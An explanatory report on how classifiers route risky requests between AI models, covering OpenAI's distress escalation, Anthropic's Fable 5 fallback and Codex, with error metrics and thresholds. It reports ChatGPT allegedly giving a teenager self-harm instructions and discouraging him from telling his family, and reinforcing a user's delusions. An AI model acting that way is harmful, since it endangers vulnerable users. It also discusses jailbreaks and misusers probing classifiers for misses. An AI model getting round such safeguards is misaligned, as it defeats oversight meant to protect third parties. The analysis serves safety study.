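# Safety failures when a classifier decides which model handles risky requests

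## How a classifier chooses which model answers

A large language model is a program that learns from huge amounts of text and can answer requests in ordinary language. Companies that offer these models usually run several. Small models are fast and cheap, larger ones cost more but handle harder problems, and reasoning models work through a question at length before replying. When someone types a request into a chat window, software often chooses which model answers, rather than the user.

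A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories. A front classifier reads each request first and determines what happens to it. A router uses that judgement to send the request to one of several models, and the model that answers is called the receiving model. Developers first built routers to save money. Since 2025, the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic have also used routing as a safety measure, sending requests that look risky to a different model from the rest. When routing is used this way, the classifier's errors affect safety. A miss is a risky request that the classifier treats as ordinary, and a false alarm is an ordinary request that it treats as risky. Either error can cause misrouting, in which a request reaches a model that should not have handled it.

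### One request from start to finish

A student might upload a paper on snake venom to Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released for general use in June 2026, and ask which component lowers blood pressure. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for hypertension, after isolating the parts of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) cites this case to illustrate how hard it is to separate beneficial biology from harmful biology. But the student's question also falls under toxicology, one of the subjects on which Anthropic withholds Fable 5's full abilities from the general public.

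According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, web search results and stored memory. The venom paper could therefore trigger a switch even if the student's question alone would not.

Some classifiers, called probes, compute a score from the model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) rather than from the text itself. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives the simplest form as p = σ(w·x + b), where x is the list of activations, w is a list of learned weights, b is a constant, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. One odd word can push this score up, so in training the researchers average w·x + b over a run of consecutive words or word fragments. The probe then gives a high score only when a whole stretch of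 text looks harmful.

Next the system compares the score with a threshold, the risk score above which the classifier acts. Suppose the student's request scores 0.08 and the threshold is 0.05. The system stops Fable 5 and reruns the request on Opus 5, a less capable Anthropic model. The student sees a notice and a label with the name of the model that answered, and the conversation stays on Opus until the student switches back. If the request had scored 0.04, Fable 5 would have answered as usual, and the student would have seen no sign of the check. ChatGPT's safety routing instead works message by message, and any switch is temporary, according to Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT (quoted in Willison, 2025).

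### Four arrangements

The oldest kind of router is designed to save money rather than to manage risk. It sends easy questions to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive model, which *RouteJudge* (2026) describes as more flexible than using one fixed model. *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* (Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin, 2025) defines the goal as choosing the routing rule R that maximises λQ(R) − C(R), where Q is the quality of the answers, C is their cost, and λ is the weight given to quality.

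RouteLLM, an open-source system that researchers often use for tests, applies this idea to a pair of models. Its developers trained it on about 80,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models answered better, and on another 120,000 synthetic examples. For each question, it estimates the probability that the stronger model would win. If that probability reaches a threshold α, the question goes to the stronger model, and otherwise it goes to the weaker one (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, *RerouteGuard*, 2026). Raising α saves money but lowers quality. The savings depend on the questions. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) puts RouteLLM's savings at roughly 3.66 times on a benchmark of open-ended conversation, but only 1.49 times on school mathematics and 1.41 times on multiple-choice questions.

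Kassem and colleagues found that these routers often respond to a question's topic rather than its difficulty. The routers sent nearly every coding and arithmetic problem to the expensive model, even the trivial ones. An error usually wastes the operator's money or gives the user a worse answer, but the formula has no term for harm, so the router places a dangerous request according to what it resembles. In the same tests, most of the plainly harmful prompts went to the weaker model, which complied with them far more readily.

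A cascade is a chain of models or checks in which a later, more expensive stage receives only what an earlier stage passes on. Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic built one to stop people from extracting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first classifier screens every exchange and flags roughly 10% of traffic for a second classifier, which costs about three times as much to run. The first stage still accounts for about 77% of the total cost because it runs on everything. The designers can accept many false alarms at the first stage, since a flag there leads only to a closer look. Misses are more serious because the second classifier never examines an exchange that the first one lets through.

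The stages of a cascade can check for different things. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a system in which a fast classifier determines only whether the content concerns biology, and a reasoning model then judges whether a response falls into a category of biological threat. The first stage misses a biological exchange when the classifier does not recognize it as biology.

Escalation means routing a risky request to a model that the developer thinks will handle it more carefully. In the best-known example, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that some conversations showing signs of acute distress would go to a reasoning model, whichever model the person had picked. If the classifier misses those signs, a vulnerable person keeps talking to the less careful model.

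Fallback does the opposite, sending a risky request to a less capable model so that someone with bad intentions gains less from the answer. Fable 5's handling of the venom question is an example, and it also shows that a system can combine these arrangements. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that, in cybersecurity, a probe screens all of Fable 5's traffic, a second classifier judges what the probe flags, and the request falls back to an Opus model only after both steps. Fable 5 has the same weights (learned parameters) as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic restricts to vetted partners. If the screening misses a misuser's request, the stronger model therefore answers it.

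When the classifier misses a risky request, the request stays with the default model, as if there were no classifier. That default is the less careful model in escalation and the more dangerous one in fallback. The harm from a miss in escalation falls on the user, who in most cases was not trying to get past the classifier. In fallback it falls on third parties, and the users whose requests matter most have every reason to look for misses and exploit them. An anxious but safe user who is escalated by mistake loses little by getting a slower, more careful answer, but a vaccine researcher who is mistakenly given a weaker model may be unable to use the product for work.

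### Why developers route instead of refusing

A developer can reduce risk on a single model through safety training, which teaches the model to decline dangerous requests, or by adding a classifier that blocks them. The classifier is useful because safety training alone is not enough. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) acknowledges that models with extensive safety training remain vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around safeguards.

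The case against outright refusal is that many questions can be answered either safely or dangerously. OpenAI argues in the *GPT-5 System Card* that choosing between full help and refusal works poorly when the user's intent is unclear, especially in biology and cybersecurity, where a general explanation may be harmless but a detailed protocol is not. It therefore trained the model with a method called "safe-completions", which rewards giving as much help as the safety policy allows and bases the judgement on the answer instead of the person asking. In OpenAI's own comparisons, the resulting responses were safer and more helpful than those of an earlier model trained to refuse.

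Routing still has the problem that OpenAI describes, because a classifier must make a yes-or-no judgement about an ambiguous request. But when the classifier flags the student with the venom paper, the student gets an answer from Opus 5, whereas a blocking system would give none. For developers who use Fable 5 through Anthropic's programming interface, the same flag blocks the request and returns a reason unless they have switched on fallback.

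This approach appeals to developers largely because a false alarm gives the user a weaker answer rather than no answer. The developer can therefore tolerate more false alarms and launch with a crude classifier. Anthropic released Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked from reaching it, and says that waiting for a finer classifier would have delayed general access by weeks or months. Outsiders can't test that claim, which is the company's account of its own commercial decision, but it fits what Dianne Penn, a senior manager, told reporters at the time. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* quotes her describing the launch settings as "deliberately more conservative" and expecting some legitimate scientific work to go to the weaker model. A separate classifier also lets the developer correct such settings later without retraining the main model, as Anthropic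 did for biology that August.

Using a classifier to choose the model saves money and time, because sending every request to the most careful model would be expensive and slow. The classifier itself can be very cheap to run, and Anthropic puts the extra computing cost of its newer two-stage design at about 1%. Zhang and colleagues cite an outside estimate that the router in GPT-5, which picks between a fast model and a reasoning model, saves OpenAI about $1.86 billion a year. Users' impatience may matter as much as the computing bill. The Decoder reported that OpenAI later removed that router for free users and those on its $5 plan and gave them the fast model by default, which suggests that most people do not want to wait minutes for a better answer.

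In practice, developers combine these methods. OpenAI's coding tool Codex relies on safety training to refuse plainly malicious requests and uses classifiers to detect suspicious activity that is harder to judge. According to *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026), the classifiers move high-risk requests to the less capable GPT-5.2. If a classifier misses a risky request, the model that receives it may still refuse. How much protection this adds depends on the model, and in escalation a missed request stays with the model that is less careful by design.

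### Counting the errors

Medicine has done this kind of sorting for much longer. In an emergency department, a triage nurse ranks patients by urgency after a short conversation and a few measurements, well before anyone has a diagnosis. Under-triage means rating a case as less urgent than it is, and over-triage means rating it as more urgent. The measures clinicians use to track these errors apply equally well to a front classifier.

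The invented counts below describe a classifier that screens 10,000 requests, of which 100 are risky.

| | Risky requests | Ordinary requests | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of risky requests that the classifier flags, here 90 of 100, or 90%. Specificity is the share of ordinary requests that it does not flag, here 9,405 of 9,900, or 95%. The base rate is the share of all requests that are risky, here 1%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged requests that are risky, here 90 of 585, or about 15%. Even with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, more than five out of six flags are wrong, because ordinary requests are so much more common than risky ones. If only 10 of the 10,000 requests were risky, with sensitivity and specificity unchanged, fewer than 2% of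 the flags would be correct.

Published figures often fill in only part of this table. Cunningham and colleagues report that their final system flagged 0.05% of requests in real traffic. Even if every flag were a false alarm, specificity would be about 99.95%. The flag rate doesn't measure sensitivity, because a classifier that missed every risky request could have the same rate. Their evidence on misses had to come from red-teaming, in which people deliberately attack the system.

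Lowering the threshold would catch some of the 10 missed requests in the table but add to the 495 false alarms. The right threshold depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Some developers deliberately set it low enough to flag requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic calls this band the safety margin, and made it wider for Fable 5 than for its earlier models.

A classifier's risk scores are calibrated if they match observed frequencies, so that about 10% of the requests that score 10% turn out to be risky. A classifier can rank requests correctly and still be poorly calibrated. If a fault halved every score, the ranking would stay the same, but a developer who acts on requests scoring above 10% would now act only on those that should have scored above 20%.

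The same score can mean different things on different routers. Zhang and colleagues set each RouteLLM router's threshold at its median score, so that half the questions went to the stronger model. On the same 100 multiple-choice questions, the median was 0.59 for one router and 0.24 for another, although both scores are meant to express the chance that the stronger model gives the better answer. The two routers can hardly both be well calibrated. A question that scored 0.4 on both would have gone to the weaker model under the first router and to the stronger model under the second.

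## Sending people in distress to a more careful model

Before September 2025, ChatGPT relied mainly on its models' training to handle users in crisis. Since early 2023, OpenAI had trained the models to withhold self-harm instructions, respond with sympathy and point people to a helpline. Classifiers blocked replies that broke those rules. OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 26, 2025) that these safeguards sometimes failed, especially in long conversations.

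That same week, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide in April, sued the company. Axios, in *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis*, described two other recently publicized cases. A 56-year-old man had killed his mother and himself after ChatGPT reinforced his paranoid delusions, and a 29-year-old woman had asked ChatGPT to help word a suicide note. The chatbot did not urge her to end her life, but it alerted nobody, whereas a human therapist would have had to report the danger. A more careful model might have challenged the man's delusions, but switching models would not have alerted anyone to the woman's danger, because routing changes only which model answers.

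On September 2 OpenAI announced a plan to escalate some conversations with users in acute distress to a reasoning model, partly because such models take more account of context. OpenAI also trains them with deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to reason about written safety rules before answering. In OpenAI's tests, these models followed safety guidelines more consistently and were harder to manipulate with adversarial prompts. Resistance to manipulation has little to do with distress, since most people in crisis aren't trying to trick the model. Consistency is more relevant, but it helps only if the guidelines describe a good reply, and clinicians often disagree about what a good reply is.

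### What sets off a switch

The announcement gave acute distress as an example of a trigger. In late September, Nick Turley confirmed that testing had begun and described the trigger as "sensitive and emotional topics", which covers far more conversations. The German technology site heise pointed out in *ChatGPT changes model for sensitive topics* that nobody outside OpenAI could tell how sensitive a topic had to be to trigger the switch.

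The Decoder reported on one user's technical review, which found that harmless emotional or personal messages often went to a stricter model labelled "gpt-5-chat-safety". Questions about the chatbot's persona or awareness also went to that model. Other users reported similar results. These tests show that false alarms happened, but not how often, because the testers chose their own prompts and couldn't see ordinary traffic.

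Many of the people who objected were paying subscribers who had chosen an older model, GPT-4o, and could not turn the routing off. One of them, quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*, argued that adults should be able to pick a model that suits their tolerance for risk. Others called the switching patronising. In the statement that Willison quotes, Turley replied that the system handled such topics with extra care, much as ChatGPT already sent hard questions to reasoning models. He added that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked, but did not say how often harmless messages triggered the routing.

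Some false alarms are unavoidable because real crises make up a small share of traffic. In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of users active in a given week show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent in their conversations. Another 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% may be unusually attached to ChatGPT. The three groups overlap. With roughly 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million, 560,000 and 1.2 million people, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. OpenAI warned that its estimates could change significantly as its methods improve.

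The base rate is even lower among messages, with OpenAI finding explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thinking in about 0.05% of them. At that rate, fewer than 1 in 100 of the messages flagged by the classifier in the earlier worked example would show such signs. OpenAI says it has to tolerate some false alarms to detect a useful share of real cases.

The complaints suggest that a false alarm can hurt the user more than a short wait would. Someone confiding in a familiar model could experience the switch as a sudden change of personality in the middle of a painful conversation, though that is probably still far less harmful than a missed crisis.

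### The October 2025 update

OpenAI soon changed where it sent these conversations. On October 3 it updated GPT-5 Instant, its fast default model, to recognise distress and respond to it better. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, Instant now handled such questions as well as the reasoning model. Sensitive conversations would therefore go to Instant, which could answer more quickly, if the user had selected automatic switching or any non-reasoning model. Escalation now meant moving to a newer model better trained for these situations, which no longer had to be a reasoning model.

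OpenAI published measurements of the update on October 27. Automated graders scored replies in more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each area, and the first two columns of figures below give the share that met OpenAI's standard. The third column comes from clinicians who compared the new model's replies with GPT-4o's, and the last is OpenAI's estimate for real traffic.

| Area | GPT-5, August | GPT-5, October | Fewer undesired replies than GPT-4o, by clinicians' ratings | Fall in substandard replies in real traffic |
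|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Psychosis, mania and related symptoms | 27% | 92% | 39% | 65% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 77% | 91% | 52% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 50% | 97% | 42% | 80% |

The very low starting scores partly reflect how OpenAI chose the conversations. According to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company built the tests around cases in which its existing models were not yet giving ideal responses. A new model would score higher on such tests even if it were no better overall. The gains were smaller on OpenAI's older self-harm tests, which were also hard by design. On those, the share of acceptable replies rose from 87.4% to 93.3% when users expressed an intent to harm themselves, and from 80.5% to 89.0% when they asked for instructions.

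The clinicians' ratings also suggest a smaller improvement than the automated scores. For psychosis and mania, the automated graders found that failures fell from 73% of replies with the August version of GPT-5 to 8% with the update, a drop of almost 90%. The clinicians found a drop of only 39%, even though they compared the update with GPT-4o, which OpenAI considers worse in mental health emergencies than the August version. The two evaluations may have used different conversations, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but a gap this large is a reason to give the clinicians' figure more weight.

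Clinicians reviewed more than 1,800 replies and agreed with one another on whether a reply was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time. The newsletter Platformer noted that there is also little agreement on what a developer should do when a user mentions self-harm. A message with a helpline number seems better than nothing, but people can easily ignore it. There is some outside evidence that the replies improved. A laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which had earlier worked with OpenAI on a study of heavy users, found the new model significantly better in simulated mental health crises, according to MIT Media Lab's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*.

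All of these tests start with a conversation that has already reached the receiving model, so they can't measure how many people in distress the front classifier misses. The Decoder gives a figure of 1.2 million people a week with signs of suicidal planning. If the classifier missed 10% of them, it would miss 120,000 people a week. The real-traffic estimates have a similar weakness, because OpenAI can count bad replies only in conversations it has recognised as sensitive.

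### Risk that builds up over many messages

A classifier can judge each message sensibly on its own and still miss a crisis. Suppose 1 in 2,000 conversations comes from someone with suicidal intent, and a particular conversation contains six remarks that are each four times as common in those conversations as in others. Any one remark alone raises the probability of suicidal intent from 0.05% to only about 0.2%. If the six are independent pieces of evidence, together they multiply the odds by 4⁶, or 4,096, raising the probability to about 67%.

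With a 5% threshold, a classifier that assessed each message separately would never act on this conversation, while one that kept track of the earlier remarks would act at the fourth. The true probability would rise more slowly, because real remarks are not independent and anyone in a low mood may make several gloomy ones. Earlier messages can also change what a later one means. A question about who might take in a dog is ordinary by itself, but more worrying from someone who wrote last week that they saw no reason to go on.

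ChatGPT switches models message by message, but the classifier may also read earlier messages. OpenAI says its router chooses a model based on the conversation's context, though it doesn't specify how much earlier text the distress check considers.

Long conversations cause problems for the receiving model too. OpenAI gave the example of a chatbot that correctly suggests a helpline when someone first mentions suicide, but gives a harmful answer many messages later. *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is “helping people”* offers two explanations. The first is that the model compares each new fragment of text with all the earlier ones, so a conversation ten times as long needs a hundred times as many comparisons. The second is that the oldest messages drop out once a conversation exceeds the amount of text the model can process. The second explanation is more convincing, because a model can't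 take account of a warning sign it no longer has, whereas extra computation doesn't by itself make an answer unsafe. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that its latest models were over 95% reliable in long conversations, on a new test set chosen because models were likely to fail on it.

The same problem is worse in a new chat, because the conversation starts afresh. In *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), OpenAI described a partial remedy called safety summaries. A model trained for safety reasoning writes short factual notes about earlier signs of danger. The system keeps these notes for a limited time and uses them only when relevant to a serious concern, such as suicide or violence towards others. ChatGPT can then refuse a request, or answer it more cautiously, because of something the user wrote in a previous chat.

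OpenAI tested the changes on conversations that imitate high-risk situations. In long single conversations, safe responses improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others. Across separate conversations with GPT-5.5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model at the time, they improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. These percentages don't show how many responses were still unsafe, because a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%.

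In more than 4,000 evaluations by OpenAI, the notes averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower accuracy score is a concern because a mistaken note could make ChatGPT too cautious with a harmless user or leave out an important detail. In everyday chats, testers showed no meaningful preference between replies with and without the notes.

The summaries still depend on detection, since the system has to recognise a warning sign before it can write about it. But they make the system less dependent on routing. According to OpenAI, the model that answers uses the summaries directly, so they can improve a reply even when the system does not switch models.

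### When a flag changes nothing

Adam Raine's parents allege a different kind of failure. According to Hashe's *OpenAI admits ChatGPT safeguards fail during extended conversations*, they claim that OpenAI's system flagged several of their son's messages for self-harm but did not intervene, while ChatGPT gave him detailed instructions and discouraged him from turning to his family. AI Humanist's *I'll help you with it* reports that they hold both the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, liable for his death. These are allegations in a lawsuit, not established facts. If the system did flag the messages, a more sensitive classifier would not have helped, because the system had already detected the danger and the conversation continued unchanged.

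OpenAI's account of its procedures in August 2025 makes such a gap plausible. If a user seemed to be planning to harm someone else, the conversation went to a small team of human reviewers, who could ban the account or refer an imminent threat to the police. OpenAI did not refer self-harm cases to the police, citing users' privacy. The article published by MIT Media Lab and Khaleej Times adds that OpenAI's investigations team had been looking for problems such as fraud and foreign influence operations, and was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or distress. This shows how a system could produce warnings that nobody was responsible for acting on, though it does not prove the parents' claim.

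Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, examined another case, in which ChatGPT drew a user named Allan Brooks into a long delusional spiral. *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals* concludes that OpenAI's safety classifiers would probably have flagged the conversation, although it is unclear whether the company was running them on ChatGPT at the time. Adler urged OpenAI to use such tools and to scan for users at risk.

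Automatic routing closes part of this gap, since a flag leads directly to a different model without waiting for a person. Contacting someone who can help is harder to automate. OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) explains that parents who have linked their account to their teenager's may receive a notice when the system and trained reviewers detect possible signs of serious self-harm. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (October 2026) reported that testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked accounts, and that no alert arrived. A parent who receives no alert cannot tell whether the classifier missed a message or flagged it without a notice being sent.

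The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny human review team that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages it has to read. Another OpenAI feature connects people at risk of suicide with someone they trust, but Chatterjee (2026) reported in *NPR looked for ChatGPT's new crisis feature. It's hard to find* that setting it up may be difficult for a person already in crisis. Otherwise, ChatGPT mostly leaves users to seek help themselves. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*, it offers local crisis resources, suggests talking to a professional or a loved one, and in the most serious cases tells the person to seek emergency help.

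The dispute over these safeguards now extends well beyond one family. On October 14, 2026, eight state attorneys general filed separate suits accusing OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety. Their examples include ChatGPT assisting with suicide or failing to discourage it (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Four private plaintiffs sued in San Francisco the same day.

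### How the routing works in late 2026

OpenAI's last detailed public description of distress routing dates from October 2025 and is now out of date. In December 2025, the company removed automatic switching to reasoning models for free users and those on its $5 plan. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* warned that this could affect people in distress, although OpenAI had already begun sending such conversations to GPT-5 Instant two months earlier. In February 2026, OpenAI retired from ChatGPT both GPT-4o, which many rerouted users had chosen, and GPT-5 Instant, which had received their messages.

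OpenAI's release notes up to August 18, 2026 don't name a new model to receive these conversations. The most likely explanation is that newer versions of Instant took over the role. If so, people who use Instant, ChatGPT's default model, are already talking to the model they would be routed to, and routing matters mainly for people who have picked another non-reasoning model. OpenAI has not confirmed this, and it may still use a separate safety model that it hasn't described publicly.

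OpenAI's recent safety work also concentrates on the model that answers. *GPT-5.6 August Updates* includes mental health tests in which simulated users pressure the model, along with OpenAI's first tests designed specifically for users under 18. When the default model also receives flagged conversations, a person in distress gets the same model whether the classifier flags them or not, so they depend entirely on how well that model responds.

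## Sending dangerous technical requests to a weaker model

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released one underlying model under two names. Claude Fable 5, released to the general public, has classifiers that pass certain requests to a weaker model. Claude Mythos 5 lacks some of those safeguards and went to members of Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that defend important software. Anthropic had restricted its first model of this class to the same programme in April, saying it hoped to release such abilities to everyone once its safeguards could reliably prevent misuse.

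Anthropic's main concern is uplift, meaning help that a malicious person could not get elsewhere, such as from a search engine. Fallback is meant to remove the uplift while still giving an answer. At launch, the receiving model was Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next most capable model. It can discuss viruses and network security, but Anthropic judged it less useful to an attacker. Fallback therefore requires a receiving model that is meaningfully less able to help an attacker, as well as a classifier that catches the right requests.

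### What the classifiers look for

The launch classifiers covered cyberattack techniques, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training a rival model on a model's answers to copy its abilities). When Anthropic ran cyberattack tests with the classifiers set to block, Fable 5 made no progress on any task. The testers did not try to evade the safeguards, so the result shows only that the classifiers recognised undisguised attacks.

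The classifiers covered a much wider range of requests in biology. Anthropic's classifiers for earlier models had blocked a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, but the company was no longer sure that this was enough. It worried that well-resourced groups might seek help with risky research, and its models had become better at real scientific work. In one test, models had to predict how genetic changes would affect the assembly of the outer shell of a type of virus used to deliver gene therapies. Mythos-class models beat specialised protein models at this, although Anthropic had not explicitly trained them for the task. The same skill would be useful to a gene therapy company and to someone designing a dangerous virus. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) lists laboratory methods and molecular mechanisms among the launch triggers,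 which covers a large part of modern biology.

The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, memory and search results. A programmer who asks Fable 5 to tidy up a project folder might therefore be switched to a weaker model because one file contains old attack code. Switching back may not help, since the flagged material is still in the conversation and can trigger the classifier again. Anthropic recommends editing the previous message before retrying, but that won't remove the attack code from the file.

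A switch can also happen partway through an answer, because the classifiers check Fable 5's output as well as its input. If a developer has turned on Anthropic's built-in fallback, Opus 4.8 then continues from the partial text, according to Bricken and colleagues. In a program that runs several AI agents at once, only the agent that triggered the classifier switches to Opus.

Anthropic reported at launch that more than 95% of Fable sessions involved no fallback, and that in those sessions Fable 5 performed effectively as well as Mythos 5. It published the figure on release day, so the data must predate general public access. A session can also contain many requests. If every session had 20 requests and fallbacks occurred at random, a rate of 5% per session would mean that only about 0.26% of requests fell back. In practice fallbacks cluster, so an average across all users is a poor guide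 to what a particular user will see. A virologist might trigger one in nearly every session, while a novelist might never see one. The figure also doesn't measure misses, since a session with an undetected dangerous request counts as one with no fallback.

### The safety margin

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company chose a wide safety margin for Fable 5, so a request has to look very clearly safe to avoid triggering the classifier.

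A calculation shows why a developer might send risky requests to a weaker model. Let M be the harm from a miss, F the harm from a false alarm, and p the probability that a request is risky. The expected harm is (1 − p)F if the classifier flags the request and pM if it lets the request through, so flagging is better when p is greater than F/(F + M). If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1%, and the classifier should flag a request that is 98% likely to be harmless. Falling back to a weaker model lowers the threshold further, because a weaker answer harms the user less than a refusal. If fallback cuts F to a fifth, the threshold drops to about 0.2%.

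The calculation assumes calibrated scores and a known value for M. Nobody can estimate the expected harm from helping a bioweapons programme with any precision, so in practice the width of the margin is a judgement call.

The margin also protects against some attacks. Someone who finds a minor way around the classifier may only get requests in the margin past it, and those were probably harmless anyway.

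For cybersecurity, Anthropic published the categories that its classifiers learn to tell apart:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems, removal of stolen data | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (authorised break-in attempts), writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Block until Anthropic can limit access to known good actors |
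| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find, testing encryption protocols | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, installing patches, analysing logs, taking malware apart to study it | Allow, apart from occasional false alarms |

High-risk dual use is the hardest category to handle, because security professionals do this work every day. Anthropic acknowledges that a legitimate penetration test differs from an attack in who carries it out and what authorisation they have. A classifier can't reliably work out either from the text of a request, and an attacker can claim to have permission.

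Under the rule on finding software flaws, whether Anthropic wants to block a discovery depends on whether other widely available models could have made it, so the boundary moves whenever a rival releases a better model. The rule is also hard to apply in advance, because a request to look for bugs reads the same whether the code contains an obvious mistake or a flaw that only a top expert would notice.

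The cybersecurity classifiers became stricter within weeks. On June 12 the US government imposed export controls on both models after Amazon researchers reported a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic then suspended access for everyone because it could not check users' nationality in real time. Fable 5 returned on July 1 with a new classifier, which Anthropic said flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

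### The August biology update

In biology, Anthropic moved in the opposite direction. The company trains its biology classifier using a "constitution", a set of written rules about which content to flag and which to allow. Over several weeks, staff rewrote these rules to describe harmless uses in detail and asked internal and external experts for comments. They then created new training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier.

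In Anthropic's tests, the update cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% across its products. Fable 5 could now explain a blood test, discuss symptoms, help a student with cell biology, and support doctors and nurses with more of their clinical work. It still couldn't help with most professional research. Constantin (2026) noted in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that virology and toxicology were still barred. Those requests now go to Opus 5, which has replaced Opus 4.8 as the model that receives biology fallbacks.

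Anthropic published no matching miss rate. It said only that it had checked that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" for harmful content and for research with dangerous uses. The 85% drop in fallbacks doesn't show whether the new classifier misses more dangerous requests than the old one. Suppose the old classifier flagged 10,000 biology requests, of which 20 were dangerous, and the new one flags 1,500 from the same traffic. Fallbacks fall by 85% whether those 1,500 include all 20 dangerous requests or only 12.

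Anthropic says the retrained classifier is better at telling harmless questions from ambiguous ones, which can reduce false alarms without adding misses. But the company also let through more of the requests that used to fall within the safety margin. The margin was meant to catch dangerous requests that look harmless, so narrowing it probably lets a few more of them reach Fable 5.

Anthropic has published detection figures for a different check on Fable 5, described in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026). After each response, Claude receives a short instruction to assess the safety of the conversation. It reports whether the request was potentially harmful, the kind of harm, and how urgently a person should review it. This method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority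 ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%.

This check runs after Fable 5 has answered, so it can't redirect the request. The comparison is also with another automated classifier, so a dangerous conversation that both miss does not lower the score. Still, the researchers report that since June the method has uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified. They do not say whether the routing classifiers were among the methods that missed it.

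Anthropic's billing rules roughly indicate where false alarms remain. At launch, customers paid nothing for a request that a classifier blocked before any output appeared. Anthropic now charges for such requests in biology, distillation and the development of advanced language models, a trigger it has since added. It says it charges to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards, and that these categories had its lowest false-positive rates as of September 2026. Requests blocked by the cybersecurity classifiers are still free, which fits Anthropic's warning that users should expect frequent fallbacks even on routine security tasks.

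### OpenAI's routing for Codex

OpenAI introduced a similar arrangement four months before Fable 5. Its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes a coding model, the first that the company treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level, but could not rule it out.

Like GPT-5's biology safeguards, the cybersecurity safeguards have two stages. A fast classifier picks out exchanges about cybersecurity, and a reasoning model then sorts their content into low-risk dual use, high-risk dual use and harmful actions, such as stealing passwords or running malware on someone else's system. OpenAI uses the results to route some high-risk traffic to less capable models, which it doesn't name in the system card.

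OpenAI published the kind of figures that are missing for Fable 5's routing. It set the first classifier's threshold to catch at least 90% of cybersecurity content. It then tested the reasoning model on difficult examples that experts had labelled by hand:

| Content tested | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---:|---:|
| User prompts | 77.8% | 37.1% |
| Model responses | 88.8% | 24.1% |

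The reasoning model missed more than a fifth of the risky prompts, and most of its flags were wrong. OpenAI built this test from borderline cases and from attacks that had fooled an earlier version, so the model may well catch a larger share of risky prompts in ordinary use. But the share of its flags that are correct could be lower, because risky requests make up less of real traffic than of the test. OpenAI says it accepted many false alarms to catch more dangerous exchanges. It also concedes that false alarms can delay the discovery of real attackers, whose activity gets lost among the flags.

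The larger difference between the companies is how much weight they give to the user's identity. Anthropic's classifiers block high-risk security work on Fable 5 for everyone. OpenAI lets any logged-in user of GPT-5.3-Codex do such work by default, but monitors it and records risky behaviour for each account. People who often use the high-risk functions must verify their identity through Trusted Access for Cyber to keep access. OpenAI may warn other users, restrict their access or ban them.

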